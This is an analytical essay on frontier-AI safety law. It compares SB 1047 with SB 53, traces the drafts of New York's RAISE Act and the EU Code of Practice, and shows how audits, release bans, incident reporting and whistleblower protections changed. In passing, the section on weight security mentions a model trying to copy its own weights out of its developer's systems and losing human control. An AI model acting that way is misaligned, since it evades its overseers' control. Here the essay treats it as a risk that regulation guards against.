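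Legislators widened the law in two other ways in September. Every frontier developer must now report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, although the law sets no fine for smaller companies that fail to. Large developers must also "comply with" their published frameworks, whereas the July text required them to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" them. Bauer-Kahan already understood the July version to mean that companies "will have to follow" their protocols, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), but the new wording is more explicit. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

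### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

The table compares the final bill that the California Legislature sent to Newsom in 2024 with the law he signed a year later.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers covered | All developers of covered models | Main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
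| Safety plan | Published with redactions, full copy to the Attorney General on request | Published with redactions, no right for the state to see the full copy |
| Report on each new model | Statement of compliance to the Attorney General | Public transparency report at or before release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to carry out a full shutdown | No requirement |
| Dangerous models | No release or ordinary internal use if the risk is unreasonable | Developer decides |
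| Internal use | Risk assessment before use | Regular risk summaries to the state |
| Outside checking | Annual audit from 2026 | Developer discloses how far it used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some near misses | Within 15 days, mostly after death or injury |
| Public reports of incidents | No channel | State must provide one |
| Fines | Up to 10% of a model's computing cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |
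| Damages | Attorney General can sue | Existing law only |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Large cloud providers | Customer checks and the ability to shut down a customer's machines | No requirement |

SB 53 added requirements for transparency reports and regular summaries on internal use that were not in SB 1047, despite its reputation as a weaker version of that bill. The summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before selling it. Both bills required developers to publish a safety plan, but only SB 53 became law.

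### Can disclosure do the job?

Supporters call SB 53 "evidence-generating policy". Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that nobody yet knows which harms AI will cause, so the state should first make companies reveal what they know, then use that evidence to write better-targeted rules. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls the bill a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, but agrees that governments need developers to disclose what their systems can do and how they manage the risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that supporters see the law as a critical first step.

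Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued instead that competition might tempt leading developers to cut back on the safety frameworks most of them already published voluntarily. A legal duty would stop a company from gaining an advantage by disclosing less. This argument is persuasive, and it doesn't depend on the state ever writing stricter rules.

Critics doubt that disclosure is enough. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) measured the law against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. The result depends heavily on the choice of principles, so it is weak evidence that the law will fail. In July, the Assembly committee had compared developers without auditors to students who grade their own exams.

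The September amendments also undermine the supporters' argument. A law meant to produce evidence should collect near misses, and the California Report had recommended an incident system to learn from them. Legislators instead dropped the requirement to report thefts of model weights that injure nobody, losses of control that only damage property, and the first time a model crosses a danger threshold. The state will still learn a good deal from the published frameworks and transparency reports, but companies choose what to write about themselves in these documents.

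Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that had supported an early draft of SB 53, told the Public Press that the law would be "nowhere near good enough" if California never passed another one on AI safety. Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update the law, but proposals to amend it followed in 2026.

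## What did New York's RAISE Act lose before it took effect?

In June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it, and the rewritten law follows SB 53 closely. Before the June vote, legislators had already removed an annual audit and whistleblower protections.

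### The three versions

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the act. Gounardes introduced the first version, S.6953, on 27 March 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Both houses passed a revised version, S.6953-B, on 12 June, and Hochul signed it (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). The changes she had negotiated followed in January 2026 as S.8828 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

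All three versions use the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. They differ on most other points:

| Subject | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | Every year | None | None |
| Dangerous models | No release or ordinary internal use if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Same | Developer decides |
| State access to the full safety plan | Attorney General, on request | Attorney General and homeland security division, on request | No right of access, but regulators may add one |
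| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5%, then 15%, of the computing cost of the developer's frontier models | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | No provision | No provision |
| Main duties apply to | Developers that spent over $100 million on training | Same | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
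| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some near misses | Same | Within 72 hours, mostly after death or injury |
| Takes effect | 90 days after becoming law | Same | 1 January 2027 |

### What legislators cut before the vote

The audit in the March bill closely resembled SB 1047's. Each year, an outside auditor would check compliance with the act's safety requirements, including the ban on dangerous releases. The public would get a redacted report, and the Attorney General could request the full one.

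The weak point was timing. Audits would have become compulsory as soon as the act took effect, or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large developer. New York's legislators could have postponed the audit, as California's Assembly committee did when it chose 2030 for SB 53, but they deleted it. The clause was gone by 9 June, the date that Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025) gives for the final revision. (A law firm's summary of the signed act, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), still lists an annual audit. That is a mistake, since the passed text has no such clause.)

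The whistleblower section would have protected workers who warned the developer or the Attorney General about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company wasn't breaking any law. A company that retaliated could have owed each affected employee up to $10,000.

Legislators also made it harder to hold a developer responsible for what other people did with its model. Under the March bill, a developer was responsible if its activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The June bill required that those activities be a substantial factor in the harm, that the other person's conduct be reasonably foreseeable, and that better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. The new test is closer to ordinary negligence law, so this change is easier to defend than the loss of the audit.

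The fixed maximums raised the possible fines for developers that had spent less than $200 million on computing and lowered them for those that had spent more. At $200 million, the earlier limits of 5% for a first violation and 15% for a repeat equal the fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. A company that had spent $2 billion would have faced up to $100 million for a first violation under the March version and $10 million under the June version.

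The June bill strengthened one duty by giving the state's homeland security division, as well as the Attorney General, access to safety plans. A developer could withhold from them only what federal law required it to.

### How a governor can reopen a passed bill

According to *RTFB the RAISE Act*, New York's legislature can take six months to send a passed bill to the governor, who then has ten days to act, not counting Sundays, or 30 if lawmakers are out of session. The RAISE Act reached Governor Hochul on 9 December, almost six months after the vote.

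The delay gives the governor and a bill's sponsors time to bargain. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes how Hochul uses chapter amendments as an alternative to a veto. She signs the text that passed, records the agreed changes in a memo, and the legislature enacts them the next year. Sponsors have good reason to accept the changes, because overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

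Hochul's first proposal copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She seemed to treat it as her best offer, and talks stalled because legislators would not accept such a large retreat. Legislators eventually agreed to use SB 53 as the base and won back a few provisions, including the 72-hour deadline. Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million fine, so the $3 million fine for repeat violations was also a compromise.

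The amendment repealed the entire article that Hochul had just signed and replaced it with a new one, though her approval memo described the agreement as "certain clarifications". Her complaint that the original lacked specificity explains part of the rewrite, since the new text lists ten subjects that a safety framework must cover, such as how the developer sets danger thresholds and secures unreleased weights. It does not explain why the fine was cut from $10 million to $1 million.

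On a literal reading, the act's original terms, including the ban on dangerous releases, were in force for about a week in March 2026, though nobody appears to have treated them that way. The act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after Hochul signed it, but she did not sign the amendment postponing it until 27 March.

### What the amendment took out

The biggest loss was the ban on dangerous releases, which, like SB 1047's, also covered most internal use of a model. The passed bill had also required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying any frontier model. The amended law relies on disclosure instead, as SB 53 does, so a developer that finds a serious risk can still release the model unless its own framework rules that out.

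Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the passed bill gave the Attorney General extraordinary discretion to decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk". This overstates her power, because she could only have sued, and a judge would have decided. But the bill did not define the phrase or, as SB 1047 had, list factors for a court to consider, so a developer about to release a model would have had little guidance. Legislators could have fixed that by adding such a list.

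The state also lost its right to read full safety plans, because the amended law uses SB 53's redaction rules, which give no official that right. The amendments also dropped the passed bill's requirement that developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

The amendments weakened enforcement. The passed bill let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, which could have stopped a release. The amended law mentions only fines, although it leaves remedies under other laws intact.

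The change in who must comply matters most for companies that spend heavily before they sell much. Suppose a startup spends $1 billion on training and earns $200 million a year. The passed bill would have imposed every duty on it. Under the amended law, it must publish basic information about each model and report critical safety incidents, but it does not need a safety framework, and the Attorney General cannot fine it under the act. City & State New York reports that the revenue test could also exclude developers in countries such as China, where AI companies generally earn less. Gounardes evidently still sees a gap. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a bill he introduced in October 2026 would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years.

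The RAISE Act also lost its separate rule for distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger model's outputs so that it picks up similar abilities, usually with much less computing. The passed bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended law counts later fine-tuning toward the 10²⁶ threshold but has no such rule for distillation, so a small, capable distilled model can fall outside it.

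The amendment did widen the law in a few ways. It removed the condition that a frontier model must cost more than $100 million to train, lowered the casualty threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and extended incident reporting to frontier developers of any size.

### The 72-hour deadline and the new office

The sponsors' best-known success is the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

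New York's 72-hour reporting deadline matters less than it seems to, because the state adopted SB 53's definition of an incident. The bill the legislature passed covered theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting on its own initiative, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. Now, as in California, a developer doesn't have to report a theft of weights that hurts nobody. A regulator would probably learn more from the old definition with California's 15-day deadline than from the new definition with New York's 72-hour deadline.

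The new office may be the more valuable gain. It is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, and is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers must register with it before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They must also name their major owners and pay the office's running costs. The law gives the office no grounds for turning a developer away, so registration is not a license. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, which is a small amount for a company with $500 million in revenue.

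The New York office has more power to write rules than California's officials, who can recommend changes to SB 53 but need the legislature to make them. The office may consider further reporting requirements, and the law gives as examples information about what happened after an incident and the submission of safety frameworks to the office. Regulators could therefore restore, without a new statute, some of the access that the amendment removed, though a developer might argue that such a rule covers only the redacted version of its framework.

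It is unclear whether DIGIT will have the staff to use this power. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, compliance lawyer Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, little more than three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On 17 November, after registration had opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

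The RAISE Act is also stricter than California's SB 53 in its fines for repeat violations and in its wording. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, while SB 53 requires them to describe how they "approach" risks. But the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, whereas SB 53 protects at least the employees who work on critical safety risks.

### Should New York have matched California?

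Hochul said the law created a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states while Congress had no standard, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment as a step toward more consistent rules and clearer expectations for companies that operate in several states.

This argument is a good one when applied to definitions and paperwork. If two states define a frontier model or a catastrophic risk differently, a developer needs two sets of documents and two legal opinions, which makes nobody safer. A company can now write one framework and one transparency report for both states.

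The argument is much weaker for the duties that the amendment removed. SB 53 doesn't stop a company from holding back a dangerous model, so a developer could have obeyed both California's law and New York's ban. Higher fines add no paperwork. The two states still have different deadlines, which companies can manage by meeting the shorter one. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to comply with the strictest common standard. If so, New York's stricter rules would also have shaped how companies behaved elsewhere, and the state gave up that influence along with its own protections.

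A better defense of the amendment is that California's approach was right on the merits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That would be a strong objection to a law that fixed particular tests or safeguards, but the RAISE Act's ban fixed neither, and what counts as an unreasonable risk can change with the technology. The objection is more persuasive against strict audits, because audit standards were still immature, but legislators had already dropped that requirement.

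Bores argued that the negotiations had moved New York beyond SB 53 and proved that California's law was "not the ceiling". He was right about the deadline and the new office. The uniform standard was also short-lived, because Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, a little over three months after Hochul signed the amendment.

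## What was softened between drafts of the EU Code of Practice?

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lost less in drafting than the American bills did. Its drafters published three drafts before the final text of July 2025. In those eight months they removed discrimination from the risks that every company must assess, let companies publish less about their models, and reduced whistleblower protection to an example of good practice. They also made several commitments stricter, including by setting fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. Companies that sign the final text promise not to release a model whose risks they have judged unacceptable, whereas California and New York both dropped a ban on dangerous releases.

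### The Act, the Code and the four texts

The AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign the Code, and signing is only one way to show compliance. Under the final text's safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories accept that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The second followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). CSET, a Georgetown University research center, reports that the Commission released the final text on 10 July. That was ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

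The drafters had five weeks to turn 354 submissions on the first draft into a second draft. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) warned that an unchanged passage might be one they had not reached yet. A commitment's appearance in an early draft is therefore weak evidence that the drafters had settled on it.

The number of safety commitments fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text. The actual cuts were smaller, because the drafters merged many commitments.

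The second draft also contained "key performance indicators", which were mostly numerical targets. One was for companies to define the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable for 100% of the risks they identified. The drafters removed all the indicators in the third draft, which LexisNexis (2025) describes as part of a shift from prescriptive rules to results-focused expectations. Removing most of them lost little, because they were preliminary and many measured paperwork. For example, a company could have met the 100% target with badly defined levels. But a few set useful deadlines, such as giving outside testers access to a released model within 30 days of a request.

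### The list of systemic risks

Each text has a core list of risks that a signatory must assess for every model with systemic risk. Most of the other work follows from this list. The signatory sets danger thresholds for the risks it has identified, tests for them and reports on them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

The Code's list of systemic risks initially included "large-scale" discrimination. In its comments on the first draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) asked the drafters to broaden the entry and drop the qualifier "large-scale". It argued that there was already evidence of serious bias in current models and that the drafters gave too much weight to theoretical catastrophes.

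The second draft kept the qualifier. Its core list had five entries: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, "large-scale, illegal discrimination" and loss of human oversight. The discrimination entry covered bias from the model itself and excluded intentional misuse.

In the third draft they took discrimination off the core list. It joined a group of other risks "for potential consideration", a heading quoted in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal not optional* complained that the second group of risks had gone from "additional" to "optional". The drafters' own summary, which the article quotes, confirms that companies now had to define risk tiers only for the core risks. (A risk tier is a level of danger, usually tied to particular safeguards.)

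The final text has four core risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Discrimination and privacy were partly restored. When a company lists other possible risks, it "will draw upon" examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and child sexual abuse material. It then decides which of the listed risks are systemic for its model and must fully assess only those.

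Suppose thousands of employers use a model to screen job applications, and the model tends to mark down older applicants. The second draft would have required the developer to define risk tiers for discrimination, estimate the risk and decide whether it was acceptable. Under the final text, the developer must consider discrimination but can then set it aside. It could argue that the risk is not systemic because less advanced models show the same bias, and the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The developer would still have to tell the AI Office how it identified its risks, and officials could dispute its conclusion.

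CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that Recital 110 of the Act mentions bias, discrimination and privacy. It does, but a recital explains a law and creates no duties of its own, while the definition of systemic risk is binding. Hacking and persuasion become more dangerous as models improve, whereas a weak model can be as biased as a strong one. The drafters therefore had a decent legal case for leaving discrimination off the core list. Their case for making companies' attention to it optional was much weaker, and the final text largely corrected that.

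The final text is slightly stronger on privacy than the second draft, which contradicted itself. In one passage of that draft, companies "commit to considering" the additional risks, and in another they are "invited to draw from" them.

### Testing by independent outsiders

The commitment to outside testing moved back and forth more than any other. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reports that, under the first draft, companies would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office or suitable third parties. The quoted sentence has no exemptions.

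The second draft made outside assessment conditional. A company needed it for a particular risk only in one of two situations:

- It could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market.
- It lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for example because the assessment required classified information.

The drafters explained that developers had objected to a strict mandate for outside assessment, saying there were too few qualified assessors and that they feared the commitment would become a system of official pre-approval. Other participants wanted mandatory testing. The drafters tried to satisfy both groups by specifying when outside assessment was necessary and letting companies reject an assessor's advice if they explained the disagreement to the AI Office.

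The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reversed the earlier default, so that a company would obtain independent assessments before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". Independent assessment was still "fiercely contested" the month the draft appeared, according to interface (2025), a European think tank that argued for making it mandatory.

The final text keeps outside testing as the default, with two exemptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

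1. The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, could be expected to materially increase the risk.

The company must know the reference model well, and the model must have passed a full risk assessment that the company reported to the AI Office. Models on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 qualify without a full assessment unless there is some reason to think them unsafe. This exception is generous, but it is of little use for the newest models, which are far more capable than anything sold in mid-2025.

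A company might instead try to chain exemptions by having one model tested, releasing a slightly better one without outside tests, and then using the second as the reference for a third. The requirement for a full assessment should prevent this, since the second model skipped part of the process, but the text does not explicitly rule it out.

The other exemption applies if a company cannot find qualified evaluators despite starting its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. This exemption addresses the developers' complaint about a shortage of evaluators, although a company that offers poor terms might also fail to find any.

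Samwald and colleagues also set conditions for the tests. Evaluators need enough time (20 business days is usually appropriate) and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must be independent of the company in finances, operations and management. The second draft required only "sufficient levels of independence".

Outsiders' role in the risk assessment shrank in one respect. In the second draft, they would conduct relevant parts of the assessment, which could include working out how a harm might happen. In the final text, they evaluate the model and the company does the rest. Neither version includes a third-party audit like the one in SB 1047.

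Outside researchers gained more access and protections after a model's release. A company must give an adequate number of them free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. A proposed indicator in the second draft had allowed 60 days.

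### Deciding whether to release a model

The second draft would have had companies state in their safety frameworks under what conditions they would stop developing or releasing a model. The third would have had them use their risk assessments to "inform the decision" on whether to proceed. The final commitment is much firmer. Companies "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary, and add safeguards before assessing it again.

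This is the closest European equivalent to SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases. The main difference is that a California court could have judged whether a risk was "unreasonable", while under the Code each company writes its own test of what is acceptable. For the four core risks, the test must include measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company must also leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimate the model or its safeguards fail. A company could still choose lenient tiers, but it would have to justify them to the AI Office.

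The drafters weakened the commitments that apply earlier in a model's life. The second draft required a company to have its framework ready before the final training run. The final text allows up to four weeks after the company notifies the Commission that its model falls under the systemic-risk rules. The Act allows two weeks for that notice, so the company could finish its framework six weeks after it knew that the rules would apply, when a three-month training run would be nearly half finished.

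Internal use also receives less scrutiny. Under the second draft, a company would assess a model's risks before deploying it "internally or externally". The final text requires a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market. Until then, a company that uses a powerful new model to write its own software may need only lighter tests at points it chooses, unless the results or some other change trigger a full assessment. The promise to proceed only if the risk is acceptable still covers internal use, but the company would have less evidence to judge it by.

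### What the public and the AI Office see

The clearest softening was in publication. The second draft committed signatories to publishing their safety frameworks and model reports, "or similar documents" such as the system cards that many developers already release. Signatories could redact details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. The drafters had already loosened this commitment after developers complained that publishing model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act.

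The third draft limited publication to information necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risks. The final text has a similar condition, "if and insofar as necessary", and asks only for summaries. A company with a "similarly safe" model need not publish a summary of its report. The company makes the first judgment about what is necessary and has an obvious incentive to decide that very little information meets the condition.

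The AI Office receives much more. It gets the full framework within five business days of approval and a model report with no redactions except those required by national security law. The report must justify the decision to release the model and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official can read these samples to tell, for example, whether a low score on a biological weapons test means that the model lacks the knowledge or only that it refused to answer.

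California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with redactions, but gives the state no right to read the full version. Under the Code, officials can read everything, but the public may get only a summary. The Code is better for catching a company that hides a serious problem, if the AI Office has enough skilled staff to read the reports. SB 53 is better for outside researchers because it lets them read the redacted framework and challenge it.

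The final text also gave companies more time. A model report is due when the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and take another 15 business days to finish. Regular reviews of the framework went from every six months to every 12, although a serious incident can require one sooner.

The drafters had a better reason for removing one commitment. The first draft required the model report to match the documents a company used internally to make decisions. Some participants warned that legal departments might then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. This could have discouraged companies from looking for dangers, which would defeat the purpose of the report, so the drafters instead required companies to explain the reasoning behind each release.

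### Incident deadlines

Incident reporting became much stricter. The second draft repeated the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay" and left companies to judge what that meant in each case. The final text sets deadlines for an initial report, except in exceptional circumstances:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
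| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline is counted from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in the incident. While the incident is unresolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep its records for at least five years, up from 12 months in the second draft.

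A death has a longer reporting deadline than a cyberattack. Early warning is more useful when an attack is spreading through a power grid, because officials can still limit the damage.

The final Code is stricter than the second draft about reporting violations of fundamental rights. The second draft told companies to concentrate on incidents that were easier to identify, and its examples left out these violations, even though the AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes them. The final text sets a deadline for reporting them. If a biased hiring model breaks EU discrimination law, its developer may have to report the incident, even if the developer never treated discrimination as a systemic risk.

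The rule on stolen weights is also stronger on its face than the laws of California and New York, where a theft is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. But the Code adopts the Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm, disrupted infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. A company could therefore argue that a theft is not a serious incident until someone misuses the weights. The AI Office would have the better argument, because the five-day deadline would rarely apply under that reading and signatories have agreed to interpret the Code according to its purpose.

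By contrast, the rules on reporting near misses became weaker. A measure in the first draft covered near misses, but the commitment it belonged to mentioned only serious incidents. The second draft resolved the contradiction by encouraging companies to report near misses. Under the final text, a company need not report a near miss as an incident. It should include related near misses when it reports a serious incident, and it may also have to update its model report after a near miss.

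### Security of model weights

The second and third drafts set their standards for protecting model weights using five security levels, SL1 to SL5, defined by RAND, an American research organization. The second draft called for SL3, which is meant to stop well-resourced non-state attackers, and encouraged companies to aim higher if they expected attacks by governments. The third draft made SL3 the minimum and also called for higher levels under conditions set out in its detailed measures.

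In the final text, each company sets its own security goal. The goal must cover insiders and "non-state external threats", which the drafters define as roughly ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on an operation. This is close to the kind of attacker SL3 is meant to stop, so the minimum has changed mostly in wording. The requirements above that minimum were weakened. The final text does not name SL4 or SL5, and a company must plan for a hostile government only if it counts one among its "other expected threat actors". Leaving governments out would be hard to justify for the most capable models of 2026.

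Three other changes reduced the protection:

- Earlier drafts covered related secrets, such as unreleased algorithms, but the detailed measures in the final text concentrate on the weights. A thief who learns how to train a model more cheaply may not need to steal it.
- The second draft called for frequent security reviews by an accredited third party. The final text calls for outside reviews where a company's own expertise is inadequate.
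- A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anybody can download.

The last exemption is sensible, since a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. The drafters also added a requirement that companies guard against a newer danger, a model that tries to copy its own weights out of their systems. One such safeguard is running the model in an isolated environment.

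### Whistleblowers

The second draft had a full commitment on whistleblowing that restated the main requirements of a 2019 EU directive protecting people who report breaches of EU law. These included confidential reporting channels, acknowledgment of reports within seven days and a ban on retaliation.

The third draft was shorter but broader in one way. Companies would commit not to retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office information about systemic risks, even if the worker did not allege that anyone had broken the law.

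The final text has no separate commitment on whistleblower protection. Signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture", and the text lists seven examples of such a culture, including protecting workers from retaliation and telling them about the company's whistleblower policy every year. A company could omit either and argue that its culture was healthy in other ways.

The directive still applies, and the Act extends it to cover breaches of the Act, so an employee who reveals that a company hid a serious incident is still legally protected. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no rule has less protection than under the third draft. SB 53 protects such reports better, at least for employees whose job is to manage critical safety risks.

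### The changes side by side

The table compares the final text with the second draft, or with the third where the row says so.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Always assessed | Always considered, fully assessed only if the company finds it systemic | Weaker |
| Outside testing before release | Only if the company lacks evidence or expertise | Default, with two exemptions | Stronger |
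| Outside testing after release | Access to released models | Also covers versions with the fewest safeguards | Stronger |
| Decision to release | Company describes when it would stop | Company proceeds only if risks are acceptable | Stronger |
| Internal use | Risk assessment before internal deployment | Full assessment required at least before market release | Weaker |
| Public documents | Frameworks and model reports or similar documents, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary | Weaker |
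| Model report to the AI Office | Due at release | Up to 15 business days later, with an interim report | Weaker |
| Regular review of the framework | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Weaker |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay" | Within 2 to 15 days | Stronger |
| Minimum security for weights | RAND SL3 | Company's own goal, with a similar minimum attacker | Reworded |
| Security against governments | Higher RAND levels named (third draft) | Only if the company expects such attacks | Weaker |
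| Whistleblowers | Commitment not to retaliate (third draft) | Example of a healthy risk culture | Weaker |
| Notice of large training runs | Repeated from the Act | Left to the Act | Reworded |

### Did the drafters have good reasons?

The drafters relied mainly on two principles. A commitment should be proportionate to the risk, and the Code should stay within the Act.

The second principle explains the changes to publication fairly well. None of the four duties in Article 55 of the Act requires a developer to publish anything about its risk assessments. A code that explains how to comply with a law has a weak basis for adding a new duty, so the drafters tied publication to the existing duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. They made a mistake in letting the company judge when publication serves that purpose without giving it any criteria.

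The drafters kept outside testing, although The Decoder noted that the Act did not provide for such external audits either. The Act's limits evidently left them some choice. Independent testing is a direct way to assess a risk, so it fits the Act's wording more easily than publication does.

Proportionality is a good reason for the "similarly safe" exemption from testing, since a company that makes a minor update to a thoroughly tested model should not have to wait a month for outsiders to repeat the work. But it is a poor reason to exempt the same model from publication, because a short summary takes almost no effort to write.

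The civil-society groups warned in a joint letter, also published by CDT (2025), that outside assessments would cover only the risks that developers had identified themselves. That remains true in the final text, except that every developer must include the four core risks. An evaluator hired to test a model for hacking ability has no mandate to look for discrimination, even if the developer was wrong to rule it out as a risk. Researchers who get access after release may look for it, but by then people are already using the model.

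The letter also complained that the third draft included fundamental rights only for information, which made the Code a poor model for future technical standards. The final text partly addresses this by requiring companies to consider those rights, but it still largely lets them decide what to do afterward.

### The binding law behind the Code

When the Act's rules for new models became enforceable in August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, access models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million, far above the $1 million maximum in SB 53.

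Most leading Western developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, and it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate.

The EU abandoned one proposed law outright, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people sue over harm caused by AI. Under the Commission's 2022 proposal, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and in some cases could have presumed that the company's fault caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

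A revised Product Liability Directive covers part of the gap. It treats software as a product, so a person injured by defective AI can claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it covers harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover being rejected for a job by a biased model, so an applicant harmed that way would have gained more from the withdrawn directive.

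The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, affects the same applicant. It would have postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, which include hiring, by up to 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. Those rules are the Act's main protection against biased hiring software, so a delay makes the Code's weaker treatment of discrimination matter more. The proposal left the four duties for models with systemic risk in place. It would also have put the AI Office in charge of supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

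## Would the missing duties have applied to the Hugging Face break-in of 2026?

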